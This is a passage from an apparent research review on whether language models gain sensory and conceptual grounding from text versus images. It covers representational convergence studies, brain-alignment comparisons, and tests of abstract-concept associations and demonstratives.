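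In the experiment with Gemma, the synthesised image passes through the image encoder, so the encoder may supply most of the visual detail. The word's vector may contain only enough information to identify the animal, much as a catalogue number identifies a picture without containing any of it. Wybitul and colleagues, however, take a recognisable image as evidence that the vector contained visual information.

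Matching single words to pictures is also not enough to combine them into a scene. Even if a model's vector for "rectangle" resembles its vectors for pictures of rectangles, the model still has to work out that a set of shuffled coordinates describes a rectangle.

The connection can also have gaps. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026), a combined model failed to recognise a concept that its image encoder and language model had each learned separately, because the concept was missing from the data used to connect them. Models also fail in the opposite direction from shape counting. According to *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, they are about half as good at recalling facts about something when they receive its picture instead of its name.

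A model's vectors may contain information that plays no part in its answer. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such information inert, and call information that affects the answer deployable. They arranged unrelated words on a grid that the models weren't shown, then gave the models a long sequence of words produced by stepping from one square to a neighbouring one. The models' vectors came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The researchers then gave examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The open models scored about 40% at best on a four-by-four grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The information that probes found about rectangles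 may also be inert.

Researchers can change what a model reports seeing by adding a concept's vector, derived from text, to the model's internal state. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, did this to Gemma 3 27B while it answered questions about a plain grey image. The model reported seeing the concept in 23% of trials, and in 51% when they doubled the vector's strength. The vector may simply have made the concept's word more likely to appear anywhere in the answer. Either way, an effect that researchers produce by adding a vector may be weak during ordinary reading.

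### Removing the visual direction

The strongest evidence that models use vision-like vectors when they read comes from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. Researchers deleted the direction that separates a model's text vectors from its image vectors. In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that learned from text and images together, this lowered accuracy on following written directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6 points. Deleting random directions had no comparable effect.

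It is less clear whether training on images created this dependence. Deleting the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered its accuracy on written directions by only 2 points. But Meta trained the two models separately, so a direction that matters in one may have no meaning in the other.

The Qwen models provide a better comparison because they come in matched pairs. When the researchers took the direction from Qwen2.5-VL and deleted it from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on logic tasks. In the next generation, the difference was about 34 points in the text-only model and 30 in the vision-language model, though the text-only model also lost about 5 points on every task. The paper concludes that training on images strengthens and cleans up a structure that was already there. The results are better evidence that the structure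 was already there than that images strengthen it, which fits the finding that vision did not improve Qwen's shape counting.

A drop in accuracy after a deletion shows that the model now relies on the direction, but not that it reads better than it did before training on images. The paper leaves open whether anything resembling an image forms inside the model.

Vision-language models sometimes beat their text-only counterparts on text tasks, but this doesn't necessarily mean they picture what they read. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) tested models on long lists of statements such as "John lives in Mumbai". On one such test, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 76.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the text-only Qwen3-8B. To find out why, they trained a small model on written lists of coloured shapes. The model learned to rely on an item's position in the list,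 a shortcut that failed on longer lists, and it scored 37.2% on those. After further training with images of the shapes, where position was a poor guide, the model matched items by their content and scored 69.5% on the longer written lists. Exposure to longer inputs explains part of the gain, since adding filler tokens to the text-only training raised the score to 57.5%.

The images helped by breaking a bad reading habit, since a picture of John or Mumbai would not help anyone remember who lives where. The same change could explain some of the vision-language models' advantage in Qin and colleagues' study, where the models had to find the relevant object in a written description of a scene.

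## Similarity to image models and to brain activity

A vision-language model learns from words paired with pictures, so its word and picture vectors can hardly be independent. A model trained only on text and a model trained only on images have no such link. If perception gives concepts a structure that text lacks, these two models should organise the same things differently. For example, the image model might put a lemon next to a tennis ball, while the text-only model puts it next to a lime.

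*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. On this view, text and images are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, so a good enough model of either would represent that world in much the same way. A text-only model would then have some grounding in the visual world without training on paired text and images, and adding images might mainly help it learn faster.

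### Why separate models might converge

Part of the case is informal. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways of representing the world than a model that does one, and larger models are more likely to find the best of them. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, which no other event produces. One model learns from the pictures and another from the sentences. Each practises telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the dot product of two vectors comes to equal, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations:

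PMI(a, b) = ln ( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If it rains 10% of the time and umbrellas are open 5% of the time, the two would coincide 0.5% of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 2% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is 1.39. In this world, sentences about rain and umbrellas occur together exactly as often as pictures of them, so the language model and the image model learn the same similarities.

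Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". When one source has less information, they expect agreement between the models to rise only as far as the shared information allows. This is compatible with the sensory grounding hypothesis, since text lacks information about smells that nobody describes.

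*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a similar result for a family of networks that learn by predicting one representation from another. The solutions again match, up to a rotation, only if the training pairs in both modalities relate the same states of the world. Balestriero and LeCun suggest this helps explain why language models only partly agree with image models.

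### Counting shared neighbours

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to an image model and the captions to a language model, found each item's nearest neighbours in each model, and calculated the share of neighbours the two models had in common. This invented example uses five items with one neighbour each and places the items along a line for each model, whereas real vectors have thousands of entries.

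| Item | Position, image model | Position, text model | Nearest, image model | Nearest, text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white lily | 0 | 1 | rose | rose |
| red rose | 3 | 0 | apple | lily |
| red apple | 4 | 4 | rose | lily |
| car | 7 | 9 | van | van |
| van | 9 | 10 | car | car |

The models agree on the lily, the car and the van, so the score is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Each item has four possible neighbours, so guessing would score 0.25.

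Guessing ten neighbours from 1,024 items would score about 0.01. The highest score that Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, which is about 16 times chance but still means that the two models differed on about five neighbours in six. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with image models. The researchers found this trend more striking than the level of agreement. More detailed captions also increased this overlap, as expected if missing information limits agreement. Arranging colours by how often they occur together in photographs gave roughly the same pattern as arranging them from text.

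### From pictures to words by rotation

If two models arrange concepts in similar ways, a rotation should be enough to turn one model's vectors into the other's. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) tested this with 14 image models and 14 language models in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* They averaged an image model's vectors for pictures of each concept, and separately averaged a language model's vectors for the concept's name in Wikipedia sentences. They used 70% of the concepts to find the best rotation, applied it to the image vectors of the rest, and looked up the nearest words among 79,059 candidates.

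For the best pair of models, the correct name was among the 100 nearest words for 64.1% of concepts. Guessing would score 0.15%, and a mapping based only on word length and frequency scored 0.6%. Results improved steadily as the language models got larger.

The exact word came first for only about one concept in 20. For pictures of a student union, the list of 100 words includes "student union" but also "training school", "youth hostel" and "orphanage". For a royal palm, it includes "oil palm" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo" and "palaeography", which share only their first three letters with "palm". The mapping finds the right region of the vocabulary, but the other words on the list also depend on quirks of the language model.

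A mapping learned from nouns alone also worked for adjectives and verbs, though less precisely. With a smaller list of 1,690 candidates, the best image model placed the correct adjective among the nearest 100 words 57.3% of the time and the correct verb 61.2% of the time. It almost never ranked the correct word first.

The best image models in this study had learned to sort photographs into categories that people chose and named, so some of the structure they share with language may come from those categories. Li and colleagues therefore rely most on the results from MAE, a model that learns without labels by filling in missing parts of images. Its results were lower, about 55% with the same language model, but still far above chance.

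In a second thought experiment, besides the octopus, Bender and Koller described a system that learns from text and from a pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to answer questions about a photograph. Li and colleagues present their results as a reply to Bender and Koller, and argue that such a system could do this if a simple rotation connects words to pictures. But they needed labelled examples to find their rotation, and Bender and Koller's system has none. As few as 297 examples were enough to do much better than chance, while every method they tried without labels failed. As with the colour wheel, text supplies the pattern, and a few examples from outside the text fix how it lines up with the world.

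Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether one model's vectors have an effect inside another model. For each word, they found the direction in a language model's vector space that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each category in 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. They then fitted a rotation on some of the category names and used it to map the language model's directions for other names into the classifiers.

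Adding the rotated direction for a category raised its odds about twentyfold relative to the other categories. The effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models, and the method also worked from classifier to language model. But on a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 20% to 23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own direction. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, so a direction for one kind of dog would mostly make a classifier favour dogs in general. The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

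This effect seems to depend on training with categories. DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, did not align with language models in this way, although its ordinary vectors did. Some of the agreement between words and pictures may therefore reflect the categories people use to label photographs, through which the image model indirectly receives information from language.

### Asking a text-only model to see

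Such comparisons usually take a model's vectors as it reads a caption. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) instead let the text-only Qwen3 models continue writing after the caption, and averaged the vectors over the generated text. They asked the models to imagine seeing what the caption described, asked them to imagine hearing it, or gave neither instruction. They then counted the neighbours that the language models' vectors shared with those of an image model and a sound model.

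The prompt to see moved the largest Qwen3 model closer to the image model and further from the sound model. The prompt to hear had the opposite effect. Neither prompt helped when the researchers used only the vectors from reading the caption, so the change comes from what the model writes.

One caption was only the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a sensory prompt, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see it, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other plates of food, as in the image model.

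Wang and colleagues tested whether adding any visual words would improve the match. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered it, so the details had to suit the scene. Rewriting the model's text without its sensory words also lowered the match. In a practical test, a text-only model answered yes-or-no questions about images from captions alone, and asking it to imagine the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%.

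These results show again that a model can have information it doesn't use. Qwen3 had learned from text what the dish looks like, but its vectors for a three-word caption did not reflect this. The results don't show that the prompt produces anything like seeing, since a person blind from birth who had read about the dish could write the same description.

### An agent that learns from action

Harnad thought that grounding required the ability to act on things as well as recognise them. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) compared language models with a simulated agent that had learned what instructions mean by carrying them out. The agent moves around a small grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys, following instructions such as "pick up the blue key". It learned by imitating 10,000 demonstrations from a program that performs every task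 correctly. Its word vectors started with no information about meaning, so any structure they acquired came from learning which actions to take.

The agent's vectors for whole instructions matched those of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek about as well as the language models matched one another. They scored 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1 on a measure based on the 15 nearest instructions. BLIP, which learned from images and captions, matched the agent equally well, but CLIP and BERT did clearly worse. Since CLIP was also trained on images, that training can't explain why some models matched the agent better than others.

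The agent had to learn that "avoid" and "stay away" mean the same thing from the movements they call for, because the phrases look nothing alike. But the test has only 108 instructions, made by combining six verb phrases, six colours and three objects. Any system that keeps track of those three things will arrange the instructions in a similar way, and picking 15 of the 108 at random would include the right one about 14% of the time. The result shows that action and text can lead to the same simple structure, but it gives little evidence about whether text conveys how heavy a box is or what lifting it feels like.

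### What the models agree about

Four studies from 2026 question how much the models really share. They reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things.

The first problem is that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to meaning. If vectors have more entries than there are items to compare, unrelated sets of vectors look somewhat alike on measures that use all the distances at once. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, recalculated the best match each time, and set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded.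 If that threshold is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correction greatly weakened the evidence for convergence in overall geometry. On one standard measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

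You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement isn't only local. They joined all the items in each model into one network, using the links with the smallest total length, and counted the links the two networks shared. In the flower and vehicle example, the image model links lily to rose, rose to apple, apple to car and car to van. The text model links lily to apple instead of rose to apple, so the two share three links out of four. In real models, this overlap also increased with model size, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction.

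The agreement fell sharply when You and colleagues also required the links to have similar lengths. At a moderate setting, 39% of the score for neighbours and 35% of the score for links remained. At a stricter setting, only 5.8% and 5.5% remained, but that setting gives almost no credit to a link whose lengths in the two models differ by 10%, so these low figures are weaker evidence against the agreement than they seem. A more telling result is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the required precision increased.

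Both studies are consistent with a weaker form of the Platonic view's main point about grounding. A text-only model can learn that roses belong with lilies without learning how similar the two flowers look.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even the agreement on neighbours. A set of 1,024 varied Wikipedia images may contain only two cars, so two models can agree that these are neighbours because no other image is a closer match. Suppose we add an ambulance to the five items in the example, at 9.3 for the image model and 12 for the text model. The van's nearest neighbour is now the similar-looking ambulance in the image model, but still the car in the text model. The score drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

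When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million images, the overlap between the language model's ten nearest neighbours and the image model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same kind still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in collections of this size, so the larger collection alone can't explain the fall. Agreement between text and images held steady only when the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1% of the collection. Both models place a car among vehicles, but the closest match may be a car in the same position for the image model and one of the same make for the language model.

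The most relevant result for the sensory grounding hypothesis comes from Koepke and colleagues' experiment with longer captions. If text-only models lacked only information, thorough descriptions should close the gap with image models. The experiment is close to the test that Chalmers's view calls for, although it measures how models arrange things rather than which questions they can answer. It used captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs. Agreement between language and image models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. In a representational similarity analysis of all the photographs, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image models.

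They conclude that the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently, even when both have it. But fine detail is not the only source of disagreement. When they compared photographs only within a category, such as one breed of dog, agreement between the two kinds of model was 77% to 85% of that between two image models, a higher share than for the whole set. Even 500 words may also leave out much of what a photograph shows. Still, this is some of the best evidence that text-only and image-only models differ in more than the amount of information they receive.

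Two models can hold the same information but arrange it differently, just as two libraries can hold the same books but shelve them by author or by subject. A different arrangement therefore doesn't show that a text-only model lacks a visual property. To show that, researchers would have to fail to find the property with a probe, or show that the model can't answer questions about it.

Gideoni and colleagues compared relations between concepts using analogies. If "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", then the vector for "queen" minus "king" plus "man" should be near the vector for "woman". They collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every model with text vectors, but less than 45% of the time for every model with vectors from pictures. Guessing would give about 1%.

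They also prove that an exact linear mapping between two models requires the same combinations of vectors to sum to zero in both, and conclude that no such mapping exists between vision and language. Li and colleagues needed only an approximate mapping that lands in the right region, so their results don't conflict with this.

The analogies also test the opposite of what the sensory grounding hypothesis predicts, because the image models are the ones missing information. The analogies come from a set written for text, and many concern facts that photographs can hardly show, such as which city is the capital of which country. A test that favored image models to the same degree might require judging which objects have the same sheen.

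Gideoni and colleagues report that image and text models differ in their similarity scores about three times as much as two text models of the same design but different sizes. Two image models trained in different ways differed almost 11 times as much as those text models, so the measure evidently responds to much besides whether a model learned from words or pictures.

The disagreement among these studies is partly about how strict the standard for convergence should be. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the standards in a hierarchy, with the convergence predicted by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis at the top and the shared neighbours used to support that hypothesis near the bottom.

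Even perfect agreement would not show what the vectors represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in bad light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs, and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs and dimly lit horses, and is always right. Two models with the same arrangement of vectors could share this ambiguity. Landau and Keren, much like Coelho Mollo and Millière, try to resolve it by looking at what a state does for the system that uses it. On either account, similarity to an image model is evidence about how a text-only model organises "dog", but it doesn't settle whether the word refers to dogs.

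### Brain activity as a yardstick

Image models have only one sense, an unusual form of vision. People's brains have had input from all the senses, so researchers also use representational similarity analysis to compare language models with brain activity, often recorded by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. If people partly re-create their experience of lemons when they read "lemon", models trained on images as well as text should match their brain activity better than text-only models do.

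Anna Bavaresco and Raquel Fernández compared word vectors from text-only models with those from multimodal models trained contrastively on images or sounds in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment* (2025). The text-only vectors were closer both to ratings of how people experience the words and to people's fMRI responses. They also captured some information about the brain responses that the ratings did not contain.

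In 2026, the same group reported that multimodality helps models match brain activity, but the two studies tested different models. The first tested contrastive models, which may have matched brain activity poorly because they learn language mostly from captions, regardless of what the images contributed. The second tested a wider range of vision-language models, including some that process words and pictures together.

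The studies also used different material. The first used words on their own, while the second used brain responses to words that people read with a sentence or a picture. A picture beside a word produces visual activity, so a model that combines words with pictures may match that activity better without having a richer concept of the word. The two results are compatible, because learning from images may help a model match how people process a word in a visual setting without improving its vector for the word alone. Neither study compares models that learned from the same text with and without images, so neither can show what the images contributed.

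Comparisons between models and brains have the same measurement problems as comparisons between models. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the choice of similarity measure can completely change which models look most like the brain. Flexible statistical mappings can also give models with longer vectors an advantage. A small difference in brain similarity between a text-only and a multimodal model is therefore weak evidence unless it appears on several measures.

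### Predicting what objects are like

An overall similarity score doesn't show which properties of an object a model captures. Dan Oneata, Desmond Elliott and Stella Frank tested specific properties in *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025). They took vectors for everyday objects from image models trained only on images, image models also trained with text, and language models. They then trained probes to predict from these vectors the attributes that people give the objects, for example that a rose is red, smells sweet and is a flower.

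The image models that had also learned from text did slightly better than the language models. The image models trained only on images did about as well as the language models, even on attributes that a photograph doesn't show, such as what a thing is for. If a sensory property could be learned only through the matching sense, none of these models should help a probe predict taste.

Categories are the most likely explanation. If a model represents pears as similar to apples and peaches, a probe can predict that pears are sweet and edible, whether the model grouped these fruits by their appearance or by the sentences they occur in. Koepke and colleagues also found that text and image models agree at the level of categories. A probe that relies on categories should do worse on exceptions such as lemons, which are fruits but taste sour. Language has an advantage here because people often write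 that lemons are sour, but it helps less with exceptions that people notice and rarely mention.

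## Abstract, social and cultural concepts

A text-only model may never learn how a lemon looks or tastes, but language might completely convey a concept like "justice", which has no look or taste. Brysbaert and colleagues' instructions to their raters implied as much. The models that Xu and colleagues tested also did best on the scales furthest from the senses.

Barsalou and others disagree, because they think concepts are built from experience. Chlapanis and colleagues give the example of "art", which might bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe and a favourite concert, as well as abstract ideas such as creativity. On this view, a model that has never felt awe would lack part of the concept. Metaphor may also link abstract concepts to the senses. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, people commonly think about things they can't perceive, such as other minds or the future,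 in terms of things they can.

On a third, intermediate view, abstract words are grounded indirectly through the concrete words they occur with. The three views predict different effects from adding images.

| Abstract concepts get their meaning from | What a text-only model lacks | Effect of adding images |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Very little | No gain, or a loss if captions are poor text to learn from |
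| Emotion, social life and bodily states | The feelings and situations | Perhaps a small gain from pictures of faces and gatherings, but none for inner states |
| Links to concrete words | Whatever it lacks for the concrete words | A gain that spreads from concrete words to abstract ones |

If images don't help, that fits both the first and second views, so researchers have to look at what models get wrong to tell the views apart.

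### Pictures for words that have none

The third view is the easiest to test with images, and researchers did so long before current models. *Combining Language and Vision with a Multimodal Skip-gram Model* (2015) describes a model that learned word vectors from text and, for some words, pictures. Only two of the abstract words tested had been paired with pictures in training. The researchers found the picture nearest to each word's vector and collected at least 20 human judgments per word on how well they matched. In about half the cases, the picture was meaningfully related to the word. For example, people strongly preferred the model's picture for "together". Concrete words did much better than abstract ones overall, but the difference was smaller among words trained without pictures.

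A relevant picture doesn't always improve a word's vector. *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing* (2018), a survey, reports that adding images made vectors for concrete words match people's judgments better but had little or no effect on abstract words. Verbs showed a similar pattern, with image-based vectors capturing similarity best for verbs that involve the body. Pezzelle and colleagues later found the same divide between concrete and abstract word pairs.

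Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and Shafaei-Bajestan (2022), in *Language with Vision*, report the opposite. They adjusted existing word vectors to fit images while preserving most of what the vectors had captured from text, and the vectors then matched people's judgments better, even for abstract words. Earlier methods may have let the images overwrite too much of the information from text. *How direct is the link between words and images?* (2022) conjectures that training on pictures of concrete things may help with abstract words by sharpening their emotional associations. Apart from Pezzelle and colleagues' study, this evidence comes mostly from small models that give each word one fixed vector, and the gains for abstract words could come from some other effect of the extra training.

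### Four things that come to mind

To find what models leave out, Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, ten times per model. The nouns and the human answers come from a 2018 German study by Harpaintner and colleagues, in which ten people answered for each word. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". These illustrate the four categories used to sort the answers: "hug" is something people sense or do, "friends" is social, "joy" is an emotion or internal state, and "sun" is only a word association.

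The score compares how people and models spread their answers over the categories:

1. For each noun, calculate the share of answers in each category. If 12 of the 40 answers for a noun are emotions or internal states, the share is 30%.
2. For each category, correlate the model's shares with people's across the 293 nouns.
3. Average the four correlations.

The researchers estimate that the correlation between two separate panels of people would be about 0.97. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38. The table shows how three stronger models divided their answers.

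| | Emotions and internal states | Word associations | Sensory and social, combined | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 41.5% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 41.6% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 38.2% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 44.3% | 0.26 |

The models gave about as many sensory and social answers as people did, but gave word associations where people gave feelings. This fits the second view fairly well, because the missing answers mostly concern inner experience. But the models also gave sensory answers for different nouns than people did. GPT-5.4's overall share of sensory answers was close to people's, but its correlation with them for that category was only 0.33.

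Larger models did no better. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.20, the lowest of all, while the version with 4 billion scored 0.27.

A second experiment used a guessing game, in which the player gives five clues to help a partner identify a word. On 235 abstract words, the best model reached 0.37 and the human standard was 0.92. On 119 concrete words, the best model reached 0.53 and the human standard was again 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts because the models did better on concrete words, but the gap is large for concrete words too.

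### Other reasons for the gap

Asking three of the leading models for 8 or 12 answers instead of four barely changed the share of emotions and internal states, so the four-answer limit probably doesn't explain why models name feelings less often than people. Asking them to recall moments when they had personally experienced the word made the match with people worse for all three. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's match from 0.27 to 0.34, improved Gemini's slightly and made no difference to GPT-5.4's.

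Some of the gap comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Given the same prompt, the original version of Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 and the assistant version scored 0.36. Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Both original versions also named more feelings than the assistant versions did. So text conveys somewhat more about inner states than an assistant's answers suggest, though even the original versions fell far short of people.

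The way answers were sorted into categories may also contribute to the gap. Human coders sorted the original answers and a language model sorted the new ones, so any difference in how they sort would make the models look less like people and more like one another. Chlapanis and colleagues re-sorted the answers of three models by hand, and the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. But the two people who re-sorted them agreed on just 68.9% of the answers, and the standard of 0.97 allows for differences between people, not between coders. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than the measured one.

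### Knowing about feelings without mentioning them

The same models did much better at rating nouns on given scales, where the best came within about 0.1 of the human standard. For example, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with "I relate this word with human emotion". Because the nouns in this test range from concrete to abstract, Chlapanis and colleagues also compared the two tasks on the 93 nouns that appear in both. On these nouns, the models averaged 78% of the human standard when rating and 32% when listing. They evidently have information about feelings that they don't mention unless asked about it.

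The effect of model size fits the idea that language conveys emotional and social meaning easily. On the emotional and social scales, the ratings of every model, even the smallest, had a correlation with people's ratings between 0.58 and 0.84. On the sensory scales, the correlation rose from −0.09 to 0.70 between the 4 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, and from −0.16 to 0.73 between the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Apparently, a small model can learn from text that "funeral" relates to emotion, but it takes a larger one to rate how words relate to colour or taste. Models of all sizes did poorly on self-motion, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12.

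Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see whether this information exists inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's vectors as combinations of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. A feature may respond mainly to one kind of information, such as food, while a single entry in an ordinary vector usually mixes several.

One study looked for features in two Gemma 3 models using 425 nouns with strong sensory, emotional or social content, or very abstract meanings. For each noun, another model wrote ten riddle-like sentences that end with it. One for "surprise" describes people who jump out of the dark on your birthday after planning a ____. The researchers removed the noun and recorded which features were active just before the model would produce it. They kept the features that responded to at least five nouns of one kind, then checked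 whether these features were more active for words that people had rated highly on a given scale.

For most of the scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Choosing the best of many features inflates the correlation, but chance alone would rarely produce one above 0.2 across 751 nouns. Some features correlated more strongly with people's ratings than the model's own answers did.

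It is less clear what these features represent. One feature has a correlation of 0.58 with the sensory ratings but responds mainly to food. Food scores high on taste, smell and colour, so such a feature can predict sensory ratings without representing sensation in general. Another feature, linked to the social ratings, responds mainly to family relations.

Chlapanis and colleagues then steered the smaller Gemma model by holding one feature at a high value while the model listed properties. The social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, and the internal-state feature raised the share of feelings by 9.4 points. This information can therefore change what the model writes. But the researchers treat the result only as a check that they had labelled the features correctly. Steering pushes the model to mention feelings for every word, rather than only for the words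 where people mention them.

### The same lists with vision

The 21 models include two text-only Qwen3 models and their vision-language counterparts. The table gives their correlations with people.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing: average | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Listing: sensory and motor | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Listing: emotions and internal states | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
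| Listing: social | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Rating: average | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Rating: sensory scales | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Rating: emotion and thought | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Rating: social | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The vision-language model had the lower average in both pairs and on both tasks. When listing properties, it fell furthest behind on emotions and internal states in the smaller pair. In the larger pair, it fell furthest behind on these and on social content, by about the same amount. When rating, it fell furthest behind on the sensory scales, which is the opposite of what the gradient claim predicts.

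These results don't show that adding images harms a model, and Chlapanis and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive, since the models in each pair may differ in more than vision. The fall from 0.81 to 0.30 on the sensory scales is too large to reflect a loss of knowledge about colours and tastes. It more likely reflects how the model handles that kind of question, since small models' ratings vary widely on these scales. The comparison is evidence against the idea that adding pictures in the usual way makes a model's abstract concepts more like people's. It can't distinguish between the first view and the second, because neither implies that photographs would teach a model what awe is.

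### "This" and "that"

The meaning of words such as "this" and "that" depends on where the speaker is and what is within reach, but also on social conventions that differ between languages. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, tested whether models had learned both the bodily and the social aspects.

In one scene, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and a third in the middle. The reader plays Ava and says, "Eat that plate of fruit." Once the fruit has been eaten, the reader has to choose which fruit is left: the fruit near Ava, near Irie, in the middle, or all of the above. More than one option can be right. If "that plate" means the one near Irie, the fruit near Ava and the fruit in the middle are left. In other versions, Ava says "this" instead of "that", or Irie is the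 one speaking.

The table shows how often people and two of the five models took "this" to mean the object near the speaker and "that" to mean the one near the other person. "You" is the role the reader plays.

| | English speakers | Chinese speakers | GPT-5.1, English | GPT-5.1, Chinese | Claude Sonnet 4.5, English | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You say "this" | 76.5% | 84.5% | 72% | 80% | 48% | 0% |
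| You say "that" | 81.5% | 52.0% | 30% | 24% | 34% | 6% |
| The other says "this" | 62.5% | 86.0% | 60% | 70% | 48% | 0% |
| The other says "that" | 64.0% | 53.0% | 30% | 48% | 24% | 0% |

English speakers clearly distinguished "this" from "that", but when the other person spoke, about a third still answered from their own position. Chinese speakers easily switched to the other person's position but disagreed about *nà*, the word for "that". About half took it to mean the object near the listener, and most of the rest the one near the speaker. The researchers connect this to a common view that Chinese speakers leave more to context.

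Depending on the model and the version, models chose "all of the above" 12% to 84% of the time, although one plate was gone. People almost never made this mistake. The instructions may have encouraged it by asking for a reply in a form that listed all four option numbers. But the task itself wasn't the whole problem, because Claude could work out what was left once it knew which cup had gone. When the sentence added a pronoun, as in "that cup of yours", Claude gave the expected English answer 80% of the time when playing the speaker, compared with 34% for "that" alone.

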